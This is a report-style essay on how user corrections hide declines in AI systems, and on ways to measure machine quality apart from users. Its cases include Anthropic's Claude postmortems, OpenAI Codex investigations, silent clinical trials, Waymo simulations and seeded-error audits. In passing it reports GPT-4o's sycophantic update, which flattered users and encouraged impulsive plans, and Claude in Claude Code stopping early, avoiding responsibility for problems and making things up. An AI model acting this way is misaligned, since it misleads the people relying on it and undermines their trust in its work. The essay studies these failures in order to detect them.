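Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and a trial release to a small group. It writes that its evaluations did not capture the decline, partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". For example, a coding agent can make a faulty change, run the program, see it fail and repair it. A test that scores only the finished program counts this as a success. The agent has corrected its own mistake, as the clinicians corrected the drafting tool's mistakes.

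Tibo's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) describes a recovery of this kind in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex edits a file by writing a patch, which lists the lines to remove and add. If the patch doesn't fit the file, the surrounding software prompts the model to try again. Sometimes the model deletes the file and rewrites it instead. This normally produces the right file, but can cause problems if something interrupts the agent after the deletion.

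Anthropic gives no figure for how often Claude recovered, so it is unclear how much of the decline these recoveries hid. The company also blames its reliance on noisy evaluations, which it had not been running continuously on the live servers, where the misrouting happened.

An old workaround had hidden the third fault. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software then picks one of the most likely. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that the software sometimes dropped the most likely token on one type of chip, and they added a workaround. The chips were calculating the probabilities at two levels of precision, so different parts of the calculation could rank different tokens highest.

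In August 2025 they corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. This exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the outcome.

Unlike a clinician's edits to a draft, the workaround left nothing to count, and engineers who didn't know about the deeper fault had no reason to look for it. More thorough testing without the workaround before release might have revealed the fault, but it was so erratic that this testing could have missed it too.

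### Why the complaints were slow to stand out

Users began reporting worse responses in early August, but Anthropic could not easily distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only late in the month, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent.

The small share of affected requests helps explain the delay. Suppose an affected request is ten times as likely to lead to a complaint as an unaffected one. With 0.8% of requests affected, total complaints would rise by only about 7%, whereas with 16% affected they would more than double. Some of the early complaints may also have been unrelated to the fault.

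The complaints also seemed to contradict each other, because each fault had different symptoms and affected different models and platforms. Misrouting on Amazon's cloud service, for instance, never exceeded 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's change to load sharing, which had looked routine. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not sent in as feedback, which made the bad responses hard to examine.

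Afterwards, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one and promised to run quality tests continuously on live servers. It also asked users to keep reporting problems, because their examples had helped isolate the faults.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

About half a year later, users complained again, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (23 April 2026) attributes the problems to three changes in the product around the models.

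| Change | In effect | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March–7 April | Shorter waits | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| Deletion of earlier reasoning, on every turn because of a bug | 26 March–10 April | Faster, cheaper return to idle sessions | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices |
| Instruction to be brief | 16–20 April | Less wordy output | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

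Reasoning effort controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. At high effort, Claude sometimes took so long that the program appeared frozen. Anthropic found in testing that medium effort was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, so it changed the default from high to medium and explained the change to users in the program. The tests had detected the decline, and Anthropic judged it acceptable, but many users did not. Users could have restored the old setting, but most kept the new default even after Anthropic added notices about the option. Even an easy correction may therefore do little to offset a decline if most people don't make it.

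The second change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug made the program delete it on every later turn as well. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The deletions also stopped the servers from reusing stored work, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

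The third change added an instruction limiting the model to 25 words between actions and 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing showed no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions and measured the effects with a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed the 3% drop.

One such drop is fairly weak evidence, because some scores will fall by chance if a company runs enough evaluations. A real drop of this size is also easy to miss. If the share of tasks solved fell from 70% to 67%, detecting the drop 80% of the time would take about 3,750 tasks per version in a simple comparison, or fewer if both versions ran the same tasks. But the score fell for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so chance is a less likely explanation.

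### Why staff did not notice

Anthropic's staff use Claude Code, but many had a version for testing new features instead of the public one. Two unrelated experiments also made the deletion bug harder to find. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff didn't catch it even when they tested public versions. The bug had already passed several human and automated code reviews, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

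Anthropic described sessions left idle for over an hour as a corner case. Willison (2026) estimated in his blog post *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that he spent more time prompting in such sessions than in recent ones. He had 11 of them open at the time. Tests based on how a company expects people to use a product can miss faults that its heaviest users encounter regularly.

Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the exact public version of Claude Code, run a broad set of evaluations on every change to its instructions, and gradually roll out changes that might reduce the model's intelligence. When Anthropic had its models review the faulty code again, Opus 4.7 found the bug if given enough of the surrounding code, while Opus 4.6 did not. This is promising, although Anthropic does not report how many false alarms Opus 4.7 would raise on sound code.

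The tests on live servers that Anthropic promised in 2025 might not have caught these problems, because the 2026 changes were in Claude Code and did not affect people who used the models directly through Anthropic's API.

### When users have changed too

Investigating complaints does not always reveal one serious fault. According to Tibo, who leads the Codex product, OpenAI began an investigation after complaints increased around the launch of GPT-5-Codex in September 2025. Neither the team's own use nor its main product figures had shown an immediate problem. The team moved all OpenAI staff to the same setup as customers and improved the feedback tool so that engineers could trace a report to the hardware involved. The team was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

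The investigation found several small problems but no large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users were also connecting more external tools and running more sessions long enough for Codex to replace the conversation with a summary, which lowered performance when it happened repeatedly. More demanding use may therefore explain part of the apparent decline, although OpenAI's summarising feature had encouraged some of that use.

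A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, had a similar episode in September 2026. According to Sina's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026), OpenAI removed some misconfigured servers and disabled an optional experiment that had affected roughly 4,000 to 5,000 users. It also fixed a problem with "skills" (reusable instructions) written for earlier models, some of which were triggered too often or may have kept Astra from checking its own work.

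### How much users corrected by hand

In their accounts, the companies do not estimate how many people worked around the faults. A count of complaints would miss anyone who rephrased a request, tried again or switched to another product without sending feedback. Others may have blamed themselves. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, quotes a programmer who said the problems could make you "start questioning the quality of your own work". She reports that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, though the company rejects the charge that it was not transparent.

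The people who complain may be the ones best able to see a fault. Nolan reports that Dave Kennedy, head of the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code and warned that novice programmers would not catch the flaws. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the team measured it, but the warning fits the results of the experiment with silent defects.

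*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) presents Claude's analysis of thousands of one user's Claude Code sessions, which is rare evidence of how much effort a user spends correcting an agent. The user interrupted the agent 0.9 times per 1,000 agent actions in early February and 11.4 times in late March. Other figures in the analysis suggest that the early rate is based on only about 15 interruptions, but chance could hardly explain a twelvefold rise.

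The cause is less clear. In early March, benvanik began running five to ten or more sessions at once, up from one to three, which probably changed both the work and the supervision. The rate had also doubled over a period mostly before Anthropic's first listed change. The analysis links the decline to hidden and reduced reasoning. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that hiding the reasoning affected only the display and did not reduce the reasoning itself.

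In another case, however, bcherny found that the model had done no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, even though the user's sessions had all run at high effort. He suspected the cause was a feature that lets the model set how much it reasons. Anthropic did not include this among the three causes it listed in April, so the list may be incomplete.

benvanik also automated part of the correction with a script that detected when Claude was stopping too early or avoiding responsibility for a problem, and told it to continue. The script stepped in 173 times in 17 days. The analysis contrasts this with zero before 8 March, but that comparison means little, because the script was a response to the new behaviour. Such scripts make correction even harder to see, since nobody has to interrupt the agent or send a complaint.

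Other users described simpler ways of coping. In *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user wrote that even simple bugs now took many more prompts to fix, and that the model was useful only at higher effort settings. These accounts confirm that some people compensate for a decline, but people who post about one are a poor sample for estimating how many do.

Users must also be watching the agent to correct it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a user who said that people can change course when they work with the agent directly, but a fault in an automated process may go unnoticed until several tasks later. When nobody corrects the agent, its decline affects the results sooner, but it may still go unnoticed if nobody checks them.

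### An update that users rated well

In April 2025, OpenAI released a worse version of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, partly because of users' approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update made the model more sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users and also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later.

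Before the release, the model did well on most of OpenAI's evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they did not specifically identify sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. OpenAI decided to release the model because of the positive response from users, and later called that decision wrong.

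The Claude users complained about faults that tests had missed partly because the model recovered from its errors. The people in OpenAI's A/B test had little reason to complain or correct anything because the fault was pleasant, so counting their edits or retries would probably not have revealed it.

Users' ratings may also have contributed to the problem. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. This real case resembles the feedback loop that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warned about, although the ratings favoured agreeable answers and there is no sign that tired reviewers were involved.

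OpenAI noticed a problem within two days of releasing the update to everyone, through monitoring that included user feedback. OpenAI does not say which signals were decisive, so the wider group of users may have helped detect what the small test had missed.

OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block a release over doubts about a model's behaviour, even when the A/B results look good. It does not report how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine, so it is hard to judge how reliable their impressions are.

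## Evaluating the machine without its users' help

Complaints, ratings and A/B tests measure a model together with whatever its users do to cope with it. To find out whether the model itself has become worse, someone has to score its output before users correct it, preferably on inputs that users have not reworded to suit it. The methods for doing this differ in how much of the users' help they remove, how much they cost and how they can mislead.

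### Fixed tasks with independent answers

The most familiar method is to run every version of a system on the same tasks and compare its output with reference answers. The drafting clinic could choose 150 old patient messages and ask experienced clinicians to list what a correct reply to each must contain. Since the messages and lists stay the same, the clinicians' current habits cannot affect the score. At five minutes a message, writing the lists would take 12 or 13 hours. After each update, a clinician or another language model would also have to compare 150 new drafts with the lists.

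Some changes in the score will be due to chance, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. Between the two versions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed. When they ran each version twice, 2.8% of the March answers and 7.0% of the June answers changed, so chance explains only a small part of the 27%.

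Few researchers seem to make this check. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews several studies of changing models and notes that none reports how small a change it could have detected. It also describes a test of ChatGPT-5 through a model name that the provider can point at updated versions. Over two months, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed. A clinic should therefore record the exact version it tests, if the supplier reveals it.

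The choice of test questions can also decide the result. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime or composite, and its accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June version called almost every number composite, and because half the numbers were prime, it got about half right. It would have scored about 2% on a test with only primes and nearly 100% on one with only composites.

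Fixed tasks become less useful over time, as patients start to ask about new drugs or the tasks end up in a model's training data. The clinic can add new messages each year, but it should keep some old ones to compare versions.

### A fault that users would simply delete

The same 2023 study shows how a test without users can exaggerate a decline. Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 easy programming problems from LeetCode, a website that checks solutions automatically, and asked for code only. They submitted each answer as the model wrote it, then again after removing any text that was not code.

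| Model | Version | Passed as written | Passed after removing other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4 | June | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | March | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5 | June | 2% | 48% |

The June versions put three quotation marks before and after the code. The marks probably helped chat programs display the code neatly, but they stopped it from running. A programmer would delete them in seconds. GPT-4's code itself had not become worse and may have improved, though a rise from 26 to 35 problems out of 50 could be chance.

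The strict score is the right one for software that runs a model's code automatically, because nobody is there to delete the extra formatting. Chen and colleagues make this point and regard the change in formatting as a problem in its own right. But the strict score is weak evidence of whether GPT-4 had become worse at programming, and a reader who saw only the fall from 52% to 10% could easily think it had.

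Strict scoring can also exaggerate an improvement. In another test, GPT-4 answered questions through a program that searched Wikipedia, and its score rose from 1.2% for the March version to 37.8% for a later one. The March version had found some correct answers but written them in a format the program could not read.

A sensible compromise is to apply the same automatic clean-up to every version of the model and report the scores with and without it. Users work harder when the model gets worse, but a script that deletes quotation marks applies the same rule to every version. This works only for faults that a simple rule can repair, so it would not help with a wrong dose in a draft.

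### Answers from people who saw the output

The clinic could avoid the expense of writing reference answers by using the thousands of replies that clinicians have already approved, but any error a clinician missed would then count as correct. Suppose 5% of drafts are wrong and clinicians catch 80% of the errors. The measured error rate would be 4%. If the machine's error rate doubled to 10% while tired clinicians caught only 40% of the errors, the measured rate would still be 4%.

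In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured this effect in a preregistered experiment with 410 people. In the main part, participants read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, and chose which of 20 themes each one mentioned. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted as correct if at least three of them chose it. Some participants worked unaided, while others saw themes suggested by a language model.

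The researchers then scored the models against both sets of answers. They used F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds; a perfect score is 1. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the unaided answers and 0.79 against answers from people who had seen its suggestions. The corresponding averages for Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, were 0.44 and 0.79. One theme, basing decisions on data, appeared four times in the unaided answers and 19 times in answers from people who saw GPT-4's suggestions.

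Some of the suggestions may have reminded people of themes they had overlooked, so the aided answers were not necessarily worse. The task was also subjective, and people often disagreed even without suggestions. The effect would probably be smaller in a test of whether a dose is correct. But expertise does not seem to prevent it. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' agreement with a model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they could see its suggestions.

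Answers that people produce by correcting an old system's output can also make a better new system look worse. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) examined Amazon's English-to-Hindi translations, which human editors had produced by correcting an older system's output. The corrected text was closer to the old system's output in 55.3% of segments and closer to a newer model's in 23.7%. Editors had changed what they needed to and left much of the old wording in place.

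Dhaipule and colleagues then trained the newer model in several ways and scored each result against the old corrected translations. The method that most increased the share of translations passing all their quality checks, by 14.9 percentage points, came last on three of the four standard measures of similarity to the old translations. Professional translators who checked a smaller sample found a gain of 13.8 points. The method steered the model away from the old wording, so its low similarity scores are not surprising. The gains were mainly in style and fluency, while accuracy fell by 3.5 points in the translators' check, so someone who cared mostly about accuracy might not consider the new translations better.

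People who have not seen any draft should therefore write the clinic's reference answers. If they cannot do this for every message, a small set of independent answers is probably more useful than a large set taken from the clinic's sent messages.

### Replaying recorded inputs

Replay, used in the image-prompting experiment, keeps users' requests fixed while the machine changes. The clinic would need to securely store each message with the parts of the patient's record that the tool was given at the time. Computing time is usually cheap, but people still have to judge the drafts.

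Comparing two versions on the same inputs also shows changes that are not visible in average accuracy. On questions from a US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4% between March and June 2023, but 12.2% of its answers changed. The update therefore corrected some old errors and added new ones. Clinicians who had learned where the old version went wrong would not know where to look for the new errors.

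The main weakness of replay is that the recorded inputs suit the old system. When Jahani and colleagues replayed old prompts on a newer image model, they found only about half the gain that users got after adapting. Replay can also exaggerate a decline if users could recover some of the loss by rewording their requests.

The recorded inputs are also limited to what users chose to send, and Feng and colleagues list this selection as a possible source of bias when monitoring a model. If clinicians stopped requesting drafts about medicines because the old version got them wrong, a replay would contain few of these requests and could miss a change in how well the model handles them.

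Conversations are harder to replay than single requests. A user's second message responds to the old model's first answer and may make no sense after a different one. A tester can replay only the first message, or give the new model the recorded conversation up to each answer and ask for only the next answer. Either way, the tester learns little about how errors build up over a long session.

### Running silently beside current practice

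In silent running, also called a silent trial or shadow mode, a system works on live cases but staff cannot see its output. This shows how the system performs with current cases and equipment, without affecting anyone's care. The organisation has to connect the system to live data and find a reliable way to score it, and gets no benefit from the output in the meantime.

*The silent trial* describes a model for predicting whether a baby with a swollen kidney has a blockage. Its AUC was 0.90 on earlier data but 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing. The researchers found differences in the babies' ages, in which kidney was affected and in the format of the images. After they corrected these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial data. If doctors had been using the first version, they might have ignored its bad predictions and treated the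 babies properly, so the hospital could have taken longer to discover how badly it worked.

British radiology staff have used the same approach with software that looks for signs of lung cancer. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how they hid the software's results from radiologists and reviewed them afterwards, which also removed any risk of automation bias.

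Hospitals often use silent running before they introduce a system, but it can also test an update. A clinic would keep showing clinicians the current model's drafts while the new model drafted replies to the same messages in the background. Similarity to the replies sent would be a poor measure of the new drafts, because clinicians wrote many of those replies by editing the current model's drafts. A silent model that predicts illness has a similar problem if doctors are already treating patients on another model's advice.

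Silent running also cannot show whether patients do better when staff use the system. To find that out, *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) recommends a randomised comparison where possible. There is little agreement on how to run the silent phase. A review led by researchers in Adelaide found huge variation in methods and measures, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* calls the practice "not yet standardised". Two hospitals that report a successful silent trial may therefore have tested quite different things.

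### What the car would have done

A clinic can save a draft before a clinician changes it, but when someone takes over from an automated car, nobody sees what the car would have done next. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo uses simulation to estimate this.

The simulation begins with the car's position and motion just before the operator took over. Waymo feeds the recorded sensor data to the driving software and calculates the path the car would have followed. For the published results, it used the software version that was running in the car that day. Engineers had already used these events to improve later versions, so testing those versions on the same events could have made them look better than they were.

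Waymo then checks whether the simulated car would have overlapped with another road user's recorded position. An overlap does not always mean a crash. Suppose the car slows for a pedestrian who does not intend to cross, and the operator takes over and speeds up again before the driver behind needs to brake. In the simulation, the Waymo car keeps slowing and the recorded car behind seems to drive into it, although a real driver would probably have braked. In such cases Waymo replaces the recorded path with a model of how people react, including their response time and how hard they can brake or swerve. If the vehicles still touch, Waymo estimates how severe the collision would be.

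The results cover 6.1 million miles with trained operators around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019, and 65,000 miles without them in 2019 and 2020. There were 20 real contacts, counting even the most minor, and one of them happened without an operator. The simulations added 27 that operators had apparently prevented. The rate with operators was therefore about 3 contacts per million miles, and would have been about 7.5 if they had never intervened.

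These figures describe old software, but they show why a company should not judge a car only by the crashes it has under supervision. Counting takeovers would overstate the risk, because more than 99.9% of them would not have led to any contact. A contact also does not necessarily mean the machine made an error, since in nearly all 47 events another road user had broken a rule or made a mistake.

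The main weakness of the simulations is how they model other people. In one event, a car was coming the wrong way at night. In the simulation, the Waymo car stopped and the other car hit it at 29 miles an hour, because Waymo assumed the other driver was too impaired or tired to react. If that driver had swerved, there might have been no crash. In other events, a distracted driver might have caused a crash where the simulation showed none. Waymo's published results use a single predicted reaction in each case. A range of reactions with probabilities would show how uncertain the outcome is. The models are also proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check them.

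The method may be better at showing change over time than at giving an exact crash rate, provided Waymo keeps using the same models of other drivers. If Waymo changes them, it would need to rerun the old takeovers in simulation before comparing years. Each simulation covers only a few seconds, which is usually long enough to show the effects of a braking error but would miss a bad decision whose effects appear a minute later.

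A tester could do something similar with a coding agent by letting a copy continue in an isolated environment from the point where a user interrupted the original. This would show which interruptions prevented a failure and which were unnecessary.

### How many items to audit

A random audit of accepted output measures the errors that get past users, and its cost depends mainly on how rare those errors are.

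Suppose the clinic knows its usual error rate and wants an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Since it is looking only for an increase, it can use a one-sided test. The usual approximation for the number of items is

*n* = [1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

where *p*₀ is the old error rate and *p*₁ the new one.

| What the clinic checks | Old error rate | New error rate | Items needed | Errors expected at the old and new rates |
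|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original drafts | 5% | 10% | About 150 | 7.5 and 15 |
| Replies sent | 1% | 2% | About 800 | 8 and 16 |

In both cases the clinic has to distinguish a count of roughly eight errors from a count of 16. It reaches those counts much sooner by checking uncorrected drafts, because clinicians have already removed four-fifths of the errors from the replies. At 1,000 messages a month, 150 drafts arrive in less than five days, while 800 replies take more than three weeks. If each check takes five minutes, checking the drafts takes about 12 hours and checking the replies about 67.

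This comparison assumes that clinicians still catch 80% of errors after the decline. If they catch 90%, as in the earlier example, even a huge audit of sent replies will show no change.

The clinic needs a larger sample if it has to estimate its old error rate from an earlier sample of the same size, about 340 drafts or 1,830 replies in each period. Repeating the test every month would also produce at least one false alarm in almost half of all years, so a clinic that monitors continuously should use a method that allows for repeated checks, such as a CUSUM chart.

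Auditors make mistakes too. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study of AI models that extracted quality measures from hospital records, where human error accounted for nearly half of the disagreements between the AI and the staff. Suppose the auditor misjudges 5% of correct drafts and 5% of incorrect ones. A rise in the machine error rate from 5% to 10% would then look like a rise from 9.5% to 14%, and the clinic would need about 300 drafts to detect it. Having a second expert settle disagreements might therefore cost less than doubling the sample. The auditor should also not know which drafts a colleague approved, since that could influence the judgement.

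### Logging the corrections

Correction effort is the easiest measure to record, because software can count edits, retries and takeovers automatically. It measures how much work users put in to get an acceptable result, which tests of the machine alone cannot do. But as Poursoltan and colleagues point out, users may make few edits either because the drafts are accurate or because they read them carelessly.

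Time is an easily misread measure of effort. In Schroeder's experiment, people who saw suggestions in plain text took about 78 seconds per item, compared with 54 for those who worked unaided. The group with suggestions also had to answer an extra question about how helpful they were, which may explain the difference. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) recorded how long people took to correct translations but did not use the figures, because it could not verify that people had done the work as requested.

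Asking users how long they spent is probably worse. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) cites a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. A clinic that wants to know how much time corrections take should therefore log that time instead of surveying users.

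### Testing the person and the machine together

Tests of the machine alone cannot predict how people will respond to it. A fuller test measures the person alone, the machine alone and both together, on similar cases. It also needs cases the machine handles well and cases it handles badly, since using the machine may improve people's performance on the first kind and worsen it on the second.

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University published a study of this kind in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. Good ratings were high for patients who later had an emergency and low for those who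 did not.

All participants could see the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers varied the help from the AI in four ways:

- No AI.
- A predicted chance that the patient would need emergency care.
- Notes marking the data most relevant to the patient's condition.
- Both the prediction and the notes.

In their article for AI Frontiers, the researchers report that participants did 53–67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96–120% worse when they were most misleading. The percentages are relative to how well participants distinguished emergencies from other cases unaided, so a loss of 100% means roughly that they could no longer tell the two apart, and a larger loss means that they tended to get them the wrong way round. Notes alone had a similar but weaker effect. Adding notes to a prediction made little difference, even when they pointed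 to data that contradicted the prediction.

The nurses consistently got easy cases wrong when they were shown a misleading prediction. Testing the nurses and the algorithm separately would have given a more hopeful picture. Neither was better on every case, and the algorithm struggled with some that nurses found easy, so each might have been expected to make up for the other's weaknesses.

An overall average could also have hidden the problem. Suppose nine in ten predictions help by 60% and one in ten harms by 108%, which are roughly the middles of the two ranges. The average would be a 43% improvement. If the share of misleading predictions doubled to two in ten, the average would still be a 26% improvement. A hospital that tracked only the average might therefore be satisfied with a tool that misled its users twice as often as before.

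The study is a limited guide to hospitals because most participants were students, there were only ten cases, and a nurse at a bedside can look at the patient or ask a colleague. The reported figures describe the best and worst predictions, so they do not show how often a real system would cause harm. Still, the figures show that testing the machine and the nurses separately would have missed the failure.

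*Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021) used a design that could give a fuller picture of how machine quality affects people's work, because it covers the person alone, the machine alone and both together, at many levels of machine quality. In the study, 15 professionals corrected documents from 13 translation systems. They also worked on some documents with no machine translation and some with an existing human translation. No professional got two documents from the same system. Then 17 reviewers checked the results along with some uncorrected machine output.

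Morey, Rayo and Woods accept that their method is slower and more expensive than automatic tests, and that it takes a lot of planning and expertise. Most of their group's earlier studies had only 20 to 30 participants. A clinic could not repeat such a test after every update, but it could run one before introducing a tool and another after a major change. In between, cheaper tests of the machine alone would show whether it was still as good as when the clinic tested it with its clinicians. The test with clinicians may also need planted errors, because a good tool makes too few natural ones.

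### The objection that nobody uses the machine alone

A manager might reasonably object that a raw draft's error rate does not matter because patients never receive the raw draft. A test without users can also penalise a system for relying sensibly on users. For example, if nobody answers questions during the test, an agent that asks about an unclear request may fail, while one that guesses may pass.

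A machine with a higher error rate can be the better one to work with. In the example below, each tool drafts 1,000 replies and each correction takes four minutes. Tool A makes more errors, but they are obvious.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 80 | 40 |
| Catch rate | 95% | 50% |
| Wrong replies sent | 4 | 20 |
| Time spent on corrections | 304 minutes | 80 minutes |

Patients would be better off with Tool A, but a clinic that chose by machine error rate alone would pick Tool B. The objection is right that the joint result matters more for this decision.

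But the joint result does not show how close Tool A's errors are to exceeding what the clinicians can correct. If they have time for only 90 corrections a month and its errors rise from 80 to 120, at least 30 wrong replies will go out instead of four. The joint result also gives the supplier little idea of what to repair, and it leaves out the five hours of work that make the tool look good. If the clinic later sends some drafts automatically, patients will receive those drafts uncorrected.

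*MDEF-AI*, a recent framework for evaluating AI that advises doctors, calls for evaluators to document how the system performs on local patients and then, as a separate task, measure how clinicians interact with it. This separation seems right, although evaluators still bear the burden of doing both.

### Figures that belong together

For the clinic, a useful report would give the machine error rate, the catch rate, the residual error rate and the correction effort together for the same period. It should also give the number of correct drafts that clinicians made wrong, since the other figures don't include these. To compare two periods, readers need to know whether the mix of messages or the model version changed, and how large the samples were.

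The catch rate is an average over the errors that occurred, and it can fall because the errors became subtler or because people became less careful. Evaluators should therefore report the results of the joint tests separately for good and bad machine output. A clinic with little money could start by saving every original draft, since it can't recover discarded ones, and checking a random 150 of them alongside a smaller sample of the replies it sent. It can analyse the rest later.

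## Testing whether the person still catches errors

A clinic that counts corrections and audits accepted drafts can estimate its catch rate, but only from the errors its tool makes. If the tool writes 1,000 drafts a month and gets five wrong, a month's estimate is based on five errors. To get a larger sample, the clinic can plant known errors in the drafts and count how many its clinicians correct. The clinic already knows where these seeded errors are, so nobody has to search the accepted drafts for the ones clinicians missed.

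### Threat images in airport X-rays

Airports have used seeded errors for many years. Baggage screeners almost never see a real bomb, and people are less likely to find a target when it is rare. *Threat image projection* software therefore adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the scans of 1–4% of passengers' bags. When screeners suspect a threat, they press a button and learn at once whether it was fake. If it was, they inspect the same bag again without the fake image. A screener's hit rate is the share of fakes they report.

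Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million fake threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport, along with the results of 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose hit rate on the fakes was one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item. However, screeners found 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the fakes. The hit rate on fakes is therefore more useful for comparing groups or years than for estimating how many real threats get through.

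Some fake threats are probably too easy to recognise. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images. About 34% of them had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software put the threat among loose items in a tray and 8% when it put the threat in a bag. Screeners at the airport studied caught 88% of fake threats on average. If they caught every unrealistic one, they caught about 82% of the rest.

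Screeners may also come to recognize the fake images. Hit rates at the airport in Buser's study rose over the four years, but the researchers could not tell how much of the rise came from better screening and how much from familiarity with the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, and the average screener saw about 345 fakes every six months.

Fake threats are added partly to make threats less rare, but this means the hit rate is measured on screeners who expect to see threats regularly. They might do worse if the airport stopped adding them. Buser and colleagues also warn that a screener who sees only fakes may assume a bag is safe once the software confirms that it contains no fake. They recommend frequent covert tests for this reason.

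The hit rate also leaves out false alarms, so someone who flagged every bag would score 100%. The airport could not count false alarms properly because screeners also stop bags for ordinary reasons, such as oversized bottles. A clinic could avoid this gap by including some drafts it knows are correct and counting how many its clinicians introduce errors into.

### How many seeded errors are enough?

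Suppose ten clinicians share the clinic's 1,000 drafts a month equally, and the clinic plants an error in 2% of them. Each clinician then sees two planted errors a month. The table shows what we could infer about the true catch rate from a score of 80%.

| Seeded errors | Caught | 95% confidence interval for the catch rate | Time needed for one clinician | Time needed for the whole clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
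| 10 | 8 | 49–94% | 5 months | 2 weeks |
| 20 | 16 | 58–92% | 10 months | 1 month |
| 50 | 40 | 67–89% | 2 years | 2.5 months |
| 100 | 80 | 71–87% | 4 years | 5 months |
| 400 | 320 | 76–84% | 17 years | 20 months |

After five months, the clinic could hardly tell a clinician who catches half of the errors from one who catches nine in ten. Ranking clinicians on so few errors would also be unfair, because a manager who sent the lowest scorer for retraining would usually be responding to bad luck. Even if all ten clinicians truly catch 80% of errors, there is about a 72% chance that at least one will catch six or fewer out of ten.

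Results for the whole clinic are much more useful. By the approximation used earlier for audits, about 30 seeded errors give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%, and the clinic would collect that many in six or seven weeks.

Airports have the same problem on a larger scale. Buser and colleagues measured *reliability*, the share of the variation between screeners' scores that reflects real differences and not chance. If a certain number of fakes gives a reliability of *r*, then *k* times as many give

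*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

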